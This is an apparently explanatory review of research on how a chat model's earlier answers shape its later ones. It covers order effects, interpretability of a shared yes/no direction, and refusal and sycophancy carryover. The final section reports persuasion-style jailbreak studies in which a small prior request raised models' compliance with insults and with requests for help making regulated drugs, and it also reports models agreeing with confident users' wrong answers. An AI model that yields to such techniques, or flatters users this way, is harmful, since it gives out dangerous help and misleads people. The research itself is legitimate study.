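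In the same poll, the share of people who gave different answers about the two men was nearly equal in the two orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%, even though the individual ratings moved by as much as 8 points. A 2014 study found the same near-equality across 72 datasets. Wang and Busemeyer had predicted it with a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. In their model, giving an answer changes the state of belief that produces the next answer. Kang proves that the plain repetition model produces exactly the same equality, so finding it does not show which process produced the answers.

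In the quantum model, asking one question can also strongly affect the answer to the next, even when it makes no difference how the first was answered. In Wang and Busemeyer's simplified example, a person has a 0.96 chance of calling Gore honest when that question comes first. After the question about Clinton, the chance is 0.50 whether the person answered yes or no, so the order effect is 46 percentage points and the coupling is zero.

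### When answers are nearly certain

Kang tested these ideas on one small chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys, including the pair on Clinton and Gore. Three were survey questions with other names swapped in, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown. Five were new, such as whether each of two job applicants should get an interview.

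For each pair, Kang asked the first question and recorded the model's probabilities for the two possible answers. Kang then made two copies of the conversation, forced a different answer in each, and asked the second question in both. Kang weighted each copy by how likely the model was to give that first answer on its own. If the model has a 0.9 probability of answering yes to the first question, the copy with the forced yes counts nine times as much as the copy with the forced no. Finally, Kang repeated everything with the questions in reverse order.

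Kang mainly found that there was little uncertainty to study. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave more than 99% of the probability to one answer in most of the places where Kang measured it. Telling the model to answer as an average American adult in the year of the original survey hardly reduced this certainty. The model was still near-certain by the same standard in 7 of the 8 pairs with a known year.

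With answers like these, a small change to the prompt either has no visible effect or flips the answer. For the survey questions, Kang had the model reply with the letter A or B, and ran each pair twice, swapping the letters the second time. On the Clinton and Gore pair, the chance that the two answers would disagree differed between the two question orders by −0.56 with one lettering and by +0.92 with the other. These effects are large and opposite, so their average of 0.18 misleadingly suggests a moderate order effect. In four of the 13 pairs with lettered options, swapping the letters changed whether the model's answers satisfied the equality found in people. Kang concludes that researchers should check whether a model's probabilities have any real spread before treating them like the opinions of a population.

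Counting printed words can miss an influence on near-certain answers, but log-odds can make that influence look more important than it is. If a forced no lowers the probability of a yes from 0.9999 to 0.999, the log-odds fall by 2.3, nearly twice the coupling of 1.24 in the repetition example, but a user who asked 10,000 times would see only about nine more noes. A useful experiment should report both measures and include questions on which the model is undecided. In the series about animals, the model may be undecided about the meat tax, but it almost certainly isn't undecided about whether animals can feel pain. The choice of questions also affects the size of the result. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found that runs of earlier verdicts shifted later ones about twice as much where the model had been unsure to begin with.

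### Changing a single word

The best evidence on how one answer affects the next comes from Armstrong, who tested 22 open-weight models, whose internal numbers (parameters) anyone can download and inspect. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Nineteen had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat model, and the other three were base models without that training.

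Armstrong chose 120 subjects: 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups such as politicians and nurses. Each kind had its own six yes/no questions. For activities, the questions were whether the activity is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, or dangerous. Choosing one question to ask first and a different one to ask second gives 30 ordered pairs per subject, or 3,600 in total.

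In one of these pairs, the first question is whether chess is a sport and the second is whether it is mainly a hobby. The conversation opens with an instruction to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey, using only "yes" or "no". The sport question follows, with the answer forced to "Yes" in one copy of the conversation and "No" in the other. Both copies then continue with the hobby question.

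Suppose that the model gives a probability of 0.70 to calling chess a hobby after the forced yes, and 0.88 after the forced no. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the one Armstrong used:

- log-odds after the forced yes: ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85
- log-odds after the forced no: ln(0.88 / 0.12) = 1.99
- coupling: 0.85 − 1.99 = −1.14

Calling chess a sport makes the model less likely to call it a hobby, so the coupling between the two answers is negative. Armstrong averaged each result over two versions of the instruction, one listing "Yes or No" and the other "No or Yes".

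In 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, changing the first answer moved the probability of a yes to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points, up or down. The effect did not shrink steadily with model size, averaging 9 points in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 12 points in the 72-billion version. These averages include many questions for which the model's answer was nearly certain. In about two thirds of the pairs that Armstrong set aside for evaluation, the model assigned at least 99% of the probability to one answer when the second question was asked alone.

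The remaining model, Qwen3-0.6B, behaved much like the repetition model. Its second answer moved by an average of 71 points, and in every pair it moved in the same direction as the first answer. No other instruction-tuned model showed nearly as strong an effect. Qwen3-0.6B is one of the two smallest models in the set, and it was unsure about nearly every question when asked each one separately.

### The second answer often moves the other way

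In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the couplings were positive. Most would have been positive if the models tended to keep saying yes once they had started. The share of positive couplings was 19% in Llama-3.1-8B, 36% in Llama-3.1-70B, 47% in Gemma-2-27B and 12% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model Kang tested. The four models with mostly positive couplings all had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

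Some negative couplings are reasonable. A person who has just called chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. Someone who calls a tomato a fruit may well refuse to call it a vegetable, and someone who calls an animal dangerous should hesitate to call it a good pet. In these cases a consistent respondent has to change from yes to no, so measuring consistency by counting yeses would make consistent answers look inconsistent.

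The answers to other questions should go together. For social groups, the six questions asked whether most members are honest, trustworthy, competent, respected, overpaid, and concerned for the public good. All but "overpaid" are compliments, and calling most nurses honest gives little reason to call them untrustworthy. The five compliments form 20 of the 30 ordered pairs for each social group, or about a sixth of all the pairs in the experiment. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, only 12% of all pairs had a positive coupling. Even if all of those were pairs of compliments, more than a quarter of the compliment pairs would still have had negative couplings. Sensible distinctions between sports and hobbies therefore can't explain all of the model's negative couplings.

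A positive coupling is neither necessary nor sufficient for the foot-in-the-door pattern. Suppose the log-odds of accepting the meat tax are 0.41 in a fresh chat, 0.90 after a forced yes to the statement about farms, and 1.20 after a forced no. The coupling is −0.30, yet the model is more willing to accept the tax after saying yes than in a fresh chat. Something about the earlier question has raised both figures, whereas in Smith's abortion example it lowered both.

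### What the answer leaves inside the model

Armstrong then traced how one word affects the next answer. A language model processes text in layers. For every token, it holds a long list of numbers that represents the text up to that point, and each layer updates the list by adding to its numbers. Parts of the model called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Armstrong measured the difference the first answer makes by subtracting the list of numbers at the forced answer in the "No" copy from the list in the "Yes" copy. We can picture the result, which Armstrong calls the commitment direction, as an arrow pointing from no to yes. Each first question has its own arrow, which depends on that question alone because the second question has not yet appeared.

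The more closely the arrows of two questions pointed the same way, the more positive the coupling between the questions tended to be. The correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models, measured on subjects that Armstrong had not used to choose where in the model to look. Similar wording explained only part of this relationship, because a correlation of 0.27 to 0.68 remained after Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the questions' text and of the model's states before it answered.

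Later tokens pick up information from the first answer partway through the layers. To find out where, Armstrong added the arrow to the "No" copy at one layer at a time. Adding it at the very start turns the "No" into a "Yes", so the second answer changes by the full amount. Adding it after later tokens have already picked up that information has little effect. In the Qwen models, the effect dropped suddenly, somewhere between 35% and 65% of the way through the layers. In the other families, it began to fall after 15% to 30% of the layers and declined gradually.

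The ten most important attention heads accounted for the whole effect in the base models and the three smallest chat models, but only 28% to 40% of it in the two largest models. Ten heads chosen at random accounted for at most 10% in any model, so the effect is still concentrated in certain heads, but large models spread it over many more of them.

**Most of the mark is the same for every topic.** Armstrong averaged the arrows of many questions into one shared direction per model, then split each question's arrow into this shared part and a part particular to the question. The shared part carried nearly all of the arrow's influence at that layer, so a yes about tomatoes and a yes about chess leave much the same mark. Whether that mark favours a yes or a no depends mainly on the second question. Armstrong tested this by adding a step of fixed size along the shared direction and measuring how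 each second question responded. In 19 of the 20 models tested, this response predicted the sign and size of the coupling well, while the strength of the first question's mark predicted very little.

### Removing the mark

If this direction carries the effect, removing it should make the two copies give nearly the same second answer. Armstrong removed it by setting the model's internal state along the shared direction to its average value in ordinary text, for every token in the layers where later tokens pick up the first answer. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, whether or not the model was nearly certain of its second answer. Removing a random direction usually left nearly all of the coupling, and always at least 75%.

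This is much stronger evidence than the correlation between arrows and couplings, because it shows the effect of changing the suspected cause. Where the direction is removed also matters. When Armstrong removed it only at the answer token, in a single layer, between 16% and 88% of the coupling remained, because later tokens had already picked up part of it.

The removal did some damage. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by no more than 9% in 14 of the 19 chat models, but it rose by 81% in Qwen3-32B and to more than 15 times its original level in Gemma-2-27B. Gemma-2-27B also lost 23 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects.

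Most of this damage came from changing the first token of the conversation. Many models direct a large share of their attention to that token whatever it contains, and its internal values are often very large, so changing them disrupts everything that follows. When Armstrong left the first token unchanged, perplexity rose by 1.3% or less in 18 of the 19 models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B, while the coupling stayed just as small.

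The removal was meant to affect only the influence of an earlier answer, but it also changed how some models answered a single question with nothing before it. Sixteen models kept the same answer to at least 90% of such questions, while Qwen2.5-0.5B did so for 78%, Qwen3-4B for 66% and Qwen3-1.7B for 60%. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general disposition to say yes or no, and advises testing the method on the task at hand before using it in practice.

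"Commitment" may not be the best name for this effect, because it suggests that the model takes a position on chess and then defends it. The direction is nearly the same for chess, tomatoes and politicians, and it also helps to decide standalone answers, so it looks more like a general signal for yes or no. But the signal doesn't simply make the model repeat its earlier answer, because then every coupling would be positive. All the forced answers appeared under the model's own label, so the experiment doesn't show whether a yes from the user would have had the same effect.

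### How training and the system prompt change the direction

For three of the chat models, Armstrong also tested the base model each was made from. The table shows the share of pairs with a positive coupling and the share of second questions with a reversed effect, where a push toward yes along the shared direction made the model more likely to answer no.

| Model | Positive pairs, base | Positive pairs, chat | Reversed questions, base | Reversed questions, chat |
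|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 44% | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 52% | 0% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 48% | 0% | 49% |

The base models come closer to repeating their earlier answers, and instruction tuning made reversals more common in all three pairs of models. This is possibly because a base model mostly continues the pattern in the text, where one yes suggests another, while a chat model has learned to treat each question separately or to draw contrasts. Three pairs are too few to establish this, and different kinds of tuning can produce very different results. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-4B come from the same base model, but the first showed reversals on 96% of questions and the second on 14%.

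When Armstrong instructed that same model to answer as a survey respondent, 12% of its pairs had a positive coupling. When the instruction was to answer as a helpful assistant, with the same questions and forced answers, the share rose to 81%.

This reversal is difficult to explain as reasoning. Whether chess is a sport has the same bearing on whether it is a hobby no matter who is answering. A survey respondent and an assistant might answer each question differently, but the relation between the questions should not reverse for most pairs. At least in this model, the direction of the influence seems to depend on the role the prompt assigns as well as on what the first answer implies about the second.

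The reversal was not typical. Armstrong tried the assistant prompt on five other models, and the attention heads that mattered under one prompt largely mattered under the other. The share of positive pairs rose from 44% to 62% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19% to around 30% in Llama-3.1-8B, barely changed in Gemma-2-27B, and fell slightly in Mistral-7B. In three of the six models, most pairs were still not positive under the assistant prompt, which more closely resembles ordinary use.

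The wording of the task also mattered. Armstrong restated the questions as statements for the model to call true or false, a format closer to the series about animals. The share of positive pairs fell from 56% to 35% in Gemma-2-9B but hardly changed in Qwen2.5-7B. A result from yes/no questions may therefore not hold for statements, even in the same model.

Kang's pilot used only Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the most changeable of the six models that Armstrong tested under both prompts. The particular order effects in the pilot may therefore be weak evidence about other chat models. The warning about near-certain answers still applies, since Armstrong found them in most of the other models too.

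### How far the results extend

Many of the forced answers are ones the model would almost never give. Every question in Armstrong's set came first in some pairs and second in others, so models were near-certain about the first question as often as about the second. In about two thirds of pairs, either the forced yes or the forced no contradicted an answer to which the model gave at least 99% probability. A conversation in which the model denies that chess is a game might show how it handles a mistake in its own earlier words, rather than how it builds on an answer it actually gave.

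An early answer matters most when the model could easily have given the other one, as Kang's method of weighting the two copies shows. In the invented example, the model calls chess a hobby with a probability of 0.70 after saying that chess is a sport and 0.88 after saying that it isn't. If the model would call chess a sport 99% of the time, its overall chance of calling it a hobby in its second answer is 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.88, or about 0.702. The coupling of −1.14 then has almost no effect on what users would see, because the model rarely says that chess isn't a sport. If the model were equally likely to give either first answer, the same coupling would leave about half of users with a 0.70 chance of hearing that chess is a hobby and the other half with a 0.88 chance.

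The answers were also only one word long. Chat models usually explain their answers, and a paragraph on why farms cause needless pain contains arguments that bear on the meat tax. Those arguments could influence the next answer more strongly than a bare yes, or more sensibly, since the model can use their content. Armstrong also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it. A model that reasons before replying could work out that its earlier answer is irrelevant to the new question, or could just as well find reasons to agree with it. All the models are well behind current ones, and the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models ran only in a compressed form. Compression alone can change the result, since it cut the share of positive pairs in Qwen2.5-14B from 16% to 8%.

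Each of Armstrong's conversations contained only one earlier answer, immediately before the test question. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that the most recent turn has the most influence in longer conversations, so a single answer given several turns earlier would probably have less effect than Armstrong measured. Armstrong's questions also called for short judgments about familiar things, and no conversation moved from an easy claim to a disputed one.

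## Whether more earlier agreements push harder

The model has already agreed three times when the meat tax comes up, and a longer series could contain ten agreements. Each agreement might add to the effect on the model's next answer. The first few might produce the whole effect, because they are enough for the model to pick up a pattern. Or only the latest might matter, so that one agreement just before the question has as much effect as ten.

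Suppose a model accepts the tax 60% of the time in a fresh chat. In the first row of this invented example, each yes adds 0.2 to the log-odds of accepting and each no subtracts 0.2. The second row uses the same shifts but stops them after three answers. In the third, only the latest answer has an effect, adding or subtracting 0.6.

| Chance of accepting the tax | After 1 yes | After 3 yeses | After 10 yeses | After 10 yeses and a no |
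|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer adds weight | 65% | 73% | 92% | 90% |
| The first three do all the work | 65% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Only the latest counts | 73% | 73% | 73% | 45% |

If the model's acceptance rate keeps rising as the number of earlier yeses goes from three to ten, each yes adds to the effect. If the rate stays flat, the experimenter still has to test very short runs, or runs that end with a no, to find out whether the first few answers matter or only the latest one.

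### Refusals that follow refusals

*Old Habits Die Hard* treats a conversation as a chain with two states. At each turn, a behaviour such as refusing either occurs or doesn't, and its chance of occurring at the next turn depends only on whether it occurred at this one.

The experimenters used six sets of questions. Two contained trivia, to study wrong answers, and two contained objectionable requests, to study refusals. The last two measured sycophancy: the user proposed an answer to a trivia question and asked whether the model agreed. The user either expressed strong self-doubt while proposing a correct answer or claimed to be an expert while proposing a wrong one. The experimenters ordered each set so that similar questions followed one another, then ran 100 conversations of 20 turns per set with each of three open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B. Apart from an example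 exchange at the start, the models wrote their own answers. The experimenters classified the replies by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and found errors in 6.5% of the 900 classifications they checked by hand.

On SORRY-Bench, one of the sets of objectionable requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and complied 67% of the time after complying. The paper calls the sum of these two chances, 1.57, the trace. If the previous answer made no difference, the models would refuse equally often after either kind of answer, and the trace would be 1. The excess of 0.57 is the difference between the chance of refusing after a refusal (0.90) and after complying (0.33).

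The same number, 0.57, also determines how fast the influence fades. Two turns after a refusal, the chance of refusing is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.33, or 0.84. Two turns after the model complied, it is 0.33 × 0.90 + 0.67 × 0.33, or 0.52. The difference is 0.32, which is 0.57 squared, and after five turns it is 0.06.

In a chain like this, only the latest answer affects the next one, so ten refusals in a row have no more effect than one. The experimenters tested this assumption by comparing the chance of a behaviour after two or three occurrences in a row with its chance when only the latest turn contained one. The older occurrences also raised the chance, though by much less than the latest one did, so a second refusal seems to add to the effect of the first.

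### Are neighbouring questions simply alike?

Similarity between the questions could account for all of this repetition. If a model refuses to explain how to make one drug, it will probably refuse to explain how to make another, even in a separate chat. The experimenters put similar questions next to each other, so similarity must have caused some of the repetition.

They ran two further analyses. In one, they shuffled the questions so that neighbouring questions no longer had anything in common. In the other, which used only Llama-3.1-8B, they drew the conversations from a pool of just 200 questions. The same question therefore came up in several conversations, which let them compare the model's answers to it after different previous answers. The table gives each difference in percentage points.

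| Questions | Behaviour | Chance after it occurred | Chance after it didn't | Difference, similar neighbours | Difference, shuffled | Difference, same question (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing | 90% | 33% | 57 | 9 | 17 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing | 89% | 30% | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Hesitant user, right answer | Failing to confirm it | 55% | 23% | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| Confident user, wrong answer | Agreeing with it | 25% | 11% | 14 | 6 | 13 |
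| Natural Questions | Wrong answer | 74% | 62% | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| TriviaQA | Wrong answer | 44% | 32% | 12 | 1 | 3 |

Apparent carryover dropped when the conversations were shuffled, and the paper concludes that carryover depends on a coherent topic. But the same drop would occur if most of the original pattern came from similar questions getting similar answers, so the result does not favour either explanation. The differences that remain after shuffling are better evidence of influence, but they could have another source, because a behaviour that becomes steadily rarer over a conversation also clusters. Every refusal conversation opened with an example in which the model flatly refused, and if the effect of that example wore off, refusals would cluster in the early turns.

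With the question held fixed, the difference for refusals fell to 17 points on one set and 5 on the other. The comparison is rough, since the larger figures are averages over three models. The published table for this analysis also seems to have its two rows swapped, because it shows the model agreeing with the confident user 89% of the time after one such agreement, compared with 25% in the main results. Swapping the rows back would not change the differences.

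Even this analysis doesn't isolate the effect of the model's own answer. The question before the repeated one still varied, and requests the model refused were usually more objectionable than those it answered. A mild request may look more suspicious after a dangerous one, however the model replied. Forcing the model's earlier answers would remove this problem.

The conversation does change some answers, though. The models always chose the most likely next word, so a question should get the same answer whenever the text before it is the same. But Llama gave mixed answers to 9% to 33% of the repeated questions, depending on the set, and to 8% to 25% in shuffled conversations.

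The experimenters also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, leaving out the refusal sets because the companies' filters would have interfered. With the hesitant user, the difference was 23 points for GPT-5 and 40 for Claude. On the other three sets, it ranged from −1 to 14. These conversations used the sorted questions, so the same doubt applies to them.

The "geometric trap" in the paper's subtitle refers to a result from inside the three open models. The experimenters averaged each model's internal state at the start of replies that refused and at the start of replies that complied, then measured the angle between the two averages. It was 34 to 67 degrees for refusing, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for wrong answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, wider angles went with higher traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The paper suggests that a wide angle helps to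 trap the model in its current behaviour, but says that the correlation does not establish a cause. In the shuffled conversations, most of the repetition disappeared but the angles hardly changed, so a model can evidently have very different internal states for refusing and complying and still switch freely between them.

### Five to fifty earlier verdicts

Temkit varied the number of earlier answers directly. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy. They saw each of 63 test items either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 exchanges about other items. Temkit supplied the answers in those exchanges, which were 90% no, 90% yes or evenly split. The study repeated everything ten times, for a total of 84,088 calls.

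The earlier exchanges changed the majority answer in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because each majority is based on only ten sampled replies. Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points, which was no larger after 50 turns than after 5.

Temkit's scores don't match its description of the results as a pull toward the prevailing answer, with a general lean toward "no" and a stronger pull from mostly-no histories. Each score is the chance of a target answer after the history minus its chance in a fresh chat. The target is "yes" for mostly-yes histories but "no" for the other two kinds, so a negative score for those two kinds means that "no" became less likely.

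| Earlier answers | Target | Score | Change in the chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly no | "No" | −0.107 | +10.7 points |
| Evenly split | "No" | −0.097 | +9.7 points |
| Mostly yes | "Yes" | +0.049 | +4.9 points |

By this formula, "yes" became more likely after every kind of history, with the largest increase after a run of noes. The headline figure of −0.054 averages scores that count noes with scores that count yeses, so it does not measure a shift toward either answer. Averaging the last column gives a rise in "yes" of about 8 points.

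Two other results in the paper support this reading. On the code items, Temkit recorded the probability of "Yes" as the first word. In fresh chats it was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B, and it rose in both models after both mostly-no and mostly-yes histories. The paper also lists five borderline comments, including an angry customer's demand for a refund, that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected ten times out of ten in fresh chats. After ten turns of mostly noes, it accepted all five every time.

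### A run of noes that leads to yes

The pattern is even clearer on borderline items, where the models said "yes" more often when the earlier answers leaned toward no. Estimates from Temkit's statistical model imply that "yes" answers rose by about 21 points after mostly-no histories, 16 after evenly split ones and 4 after mostly-yes ones.

This looks like contrast, as in the pigeon experiments. After nine pieces of terrible code, a mediocre one may look acceptable. Temkit's earlier answers were all correct, so each no was about bad code, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the noes from the effect of the code. If contrast is the explanation, a run of yeses to excellent items would make a model judge later items more harshly, which is the opposite of a foot-in-the-door pattern.

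Contrast can't explain why "yes" also rose after evenly split histories. One possible reason is that the models start out leaning toward "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, when the options in English questions were changed from A and B to yes and no, models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had answered B, depending on the model. A history with some yeses might weaken this leaning.

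In GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, most of the shift toward "yes" on the code items came from earlier judgments rather than from the mere presence of earlier text. After fifty evenly split verdicts, "yes" answers rose by 30 points in GPT-4.1 Nano and 45 in Llama 3.2 3B. When Temkit replaced those verdicts with fifty factual exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, "yes" answers rose by 18 points in Llama 3.2 3B and by only 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano, too little to distinguish from chance.

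### Does the effect stop growing at five?

Across all twelve models, the correlation between a history's length and its score was almost exactly zero. Temkit also reports the correlation separately for mostly-yes and mostly-no histories, and it was close to zero in both. The separate results are needed because the two kinds of history are scored in opposite ways, so if longer histories produced more yeses everywhere, the effect could cancel out in the overall average. If every answer added the same weight, fifty turns would have had a much larger effect than five.

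In Llama 3.2 3B, going from 5 turns to 50 raised the probability of the word "Yes" by another 13 points when the earlier answers were mostly yes, and by another 4 when they were mostly no. The corresponding changes in GPT-4.1 Nano were small enough to be chance.

Every history in the study had at least five turns, so the results cannot show whether the effect builds over the first few answers or appears all at once with the latest. The series about animals has only three statements before the tax, so it falls in the range the study did not test.

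To test whether position matters, Temkit placed five mostly-no turns at the start, at the end or throughout a fifty-turn conversation whose other 45 turns were evenly split. The scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, and Temkit concludes that any five turns are enough, wherever they come. But when all fifty turns were evenly split, the same two models scored −0.30 and −0.45 on the same code items, an average of about −0.38. The five mostly-no turns may therefore have added nothing, which would explain why their position didn't matter.

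Another of Temkit's tests has a similar problem. Three models judged all 21 items on a subject in one conversation, with their earlier answers left in place. When the clearly good items came first, then the borderline ones and then the clearly bad ones, the share of noes rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the time the bad items began. Temkit likens this to a self-reinforcing loop, but concedes in an appendix that bad items would get noes anyway. Answers in this order showed no significant average shift from those in fresh chats.

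When Temkit interleaved good and bad items, the climb disappeared, as it would have even if the answers had no influence on each other. But the average answer moved significantly away from the fresh-chat answers, with a score of −0.116 compared with −0.015 in the sorted order. These results give little support to Temkit's recommendation of interleaving for anyone who has to judge many items in one conversation, although the near-zero average in the sorted order could hide shifts in opposite directions. Temkit's first recommendation, a fresh chat for every item, does not depend on these results.

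With the signs corrected, the study is still good evidence that a history of judgments changes later ones, and that fifty earlier verdicts usually have little more effect than five. Models probably do shift more when they are unsure. The size of the shift in either direction had a correlation of 0.47 with the model's initial uncertainty, though part of that must be chance, because ten replies vary more when the model is unsure. The corrected results don't support the idea that a run of one answer makes the model more likely to repeat it. Temkit has published the raw replies, so anyone could recompute every score as a change in "yes" answers.

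### Up to 128 answers in character

The clearest evidence that more earlier answers have a stronger effect comes from histories in which all the answers express one personality. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make statements such as that it would do whatever it takes to get what it wants. Before each test question, they inserted up to 128 exchanges in which the model's forced answers fitted a particular character, such as a psychopath or someone who believes that life has no meaning.

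The answer that fitted the character was "No" for half of the statements, so a model that only copied the word "yes" would have answered in character half the time. Llama came to answer in character almost every time. The chance of it doing so rose slowly at first, then suddenly, and then levelled off.

Bigelow and colleagues explain this S-shaped curve with Bayes' rule, treating each earlier answer as evidence about which character is speaking:

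log-odds of the character = starting log-odds + evidence from the earlier answers

The evidence keeps growing with the number of answers, but more and more slowly. Suppose the starting log-odds are −4 and the evidence equals 0.8 times the square root of the number of answers. These are invented values, but the curve has the right shape:

| Earlier answers | Log-odds | Chance of answering in character |
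|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 2% |
| 4 | −2.4 | 8% |
| 25 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 128 | 5.1 | 99% |

The first four answers raise the log-odds by 1.6, more than any four that follow, but a user would hardly notice the effect. The sudden change in the middle comes from converting log-odds into probabilities and doesn't require a moment of decision in the model. Formulas of this kind, fitted to part of the data, predicted the model's probabilities in the rest with a correlation of 0.98. When Bigelow and colleagues pushed the model's internal state toward or away from the character, the whole curve shifted to fewer or more answers respectively, as it would if the starting log-odds changed.

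They were likely to see a large effect because they had chosen characters that the model would rarely adopt by itself but could take on fully within 128 examples. In Temkit's histories, by contrast, the earlier verdicts were correct and mostly obvious, so a model could learn little from them about who was answering. This may be why fifty verdicts had no more effect than five.

The same reasoning suggests that agreeing with a statement almost everyone accepts should have little effect. Suppose 99% of people who favour the meat tax would agree that animals can feel pain, as would 98% of opponents. Agreement then adds ln(0.99/0.98), or about 0.01, to the log-odds that the speaker favours the tax. If 90% of supporters but only 50% of opponents agree that farms cause needless pain, agreeing with that statement adds 0.59. Ten yeses as weak as the first would add only about 0.1 in total. If chat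 models treat their earlier answers as evidence in this way, the number of yeses will predict the later answer poorly unless the experimenter also considers how much evidence each one provides.

Mistakes seem to accumulate as well. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studied tasks with many steps and varied the share of errors among the model's own earlier answers. The higher that share, the less accurate the model was at a given later turn, such as turn 100, and this held for large models too. Length cannot explain the decline because the number of turns stayed the same. With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was much higher, though still lower than at the start. These were errors in carrying out a task, and agreement with opinions may accumulate differently.

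### Between one and five

*Old Habits Die Hard* still has the best available comparison of very short runs. It covered refusals, sycophancy and wrong answers, and found that a second or third occurrence in a row added a little to the effect of the first. Sorted questions could produce the same pattern, because similar questions would then appear in groups of two or three. None of these studies isolates the effect of going from one to five agreements with a series of related statements.

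Such an experiment would be easy to run. Every conversation could contain the same five statements before the same final question, to keep the topic and length constant. The experimenter would make the model reply yes to some statements and give a neutral reply such as "Noted" to the rest, varying how many and which ones got a yes. If the effect on the final answer rose steadily from one yes to five, that would mean each yes adds to it. If a single yes had the full effect, but only in the fifth position, that would mean the effect comes from the latest answer.

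In most of the chat models that Armstrong tested, a yes to one question lowered the chance of a yes to the next more often than it raised it. If agreeing with some of the five statements makes a later yes more likely and agreeing with others makes it less likely, all five together may have less effect than two, and an average that shows no change could hide strong effects in both directions. The experimenter should therefore measure the effect of agreeing with each statement separately before combining them.

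## Small requests before larger ones

Freedman and Fraser first showed the foot-in-the-door effect with favours, such as displaying a small sign, rather than with opinions. The equivalent for a chat model is to make a small request that it grants, then immediately make a larger one of a kind it often refuses.

### From "bozo" to "jerk"

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. When a user wrote "Call me a jerk", the model did so in 18.8% of 1,000 conversations. In another 1,000, the user first asked it to say "bozo", which it did, and then asked for "jerk". The model then called the user a jerk every time.

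Meincke and colleagues call this technique commitment. They tested it and six others on this request and on a request for help making a regulated drug. On average, the techniques raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. When they added more insults and more drugs, the average increase fell from 39 percentage points to 28, but commitment remained the most reliable of the seven. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, the techniques worked only about half the time, because the model's compliance was often already close to 0% or 100%.

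A jump from 19% to 100% is far larger than anything in the human experiments, but "bozo" is hardly a smaller request than "jerk". The model only had to repeat its last sentence with one word changed. By asking twice, the user had also made it fairly clear that the insults were welcome. There was no version in which the user asked for "bozo" and got a refusal or a neutral reply, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the model's own insult and how much from the user's first request.

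The experiment also provides slight evidence that a friendly start isn't enough to make the model more likely to comply. As a comparison for testing time pressure, the researchers had the user ask for help with a task and mention that there was an infinite amount of time. The model promised to do its best. The user then wrote "Call me a jerk", and the model complied 13.2% of the time, less often than with no earlier turn at all. The odd remark about infinite time may have contributed to the low rate. When the user allowed only 60 seconds, the model made the same promise and then complied 85.1% of the time.

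### The 2026 experiment

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested the same seven techniques on three newer models that reason before they reply: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Every conversation ended with a request for help making one of six regulated substances. The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused. For each combination of model, substance and technique, they ran 500 conversations with the technique and 500 with a matching prompt that left it out, for a total of 126,000.

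Average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Commitment, in which the model first grants an easier request of the same kind, produced the largest rise, from 47% when the request came alone to 83%. The model's answer to the easier request was scripted, so it had no choice about granting it.

Til Jordan gives the commitment results by model in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. For Haiku 4.5, Jordan reports only the rise between the two rates, but we can estimate both from the overall averages to within about two points.

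| Model | Asked directly | After an easier request | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.7% | 65.8% | 33.1 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.2% | 86.1% | 59.9 | 2.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 82% | about 98% | 15.9 | about 2.4 |

Commitment was only the fifth most effective of the seven techniques on Haiku 4.5, which Jordan takes as a sign that the ranking of techniques depends on the model. But Haiku already complied about four times in five when asked directly, which left little room for a rise. In log-odds, commitment raised Haiku's compliance more than GPT-5 mini's.

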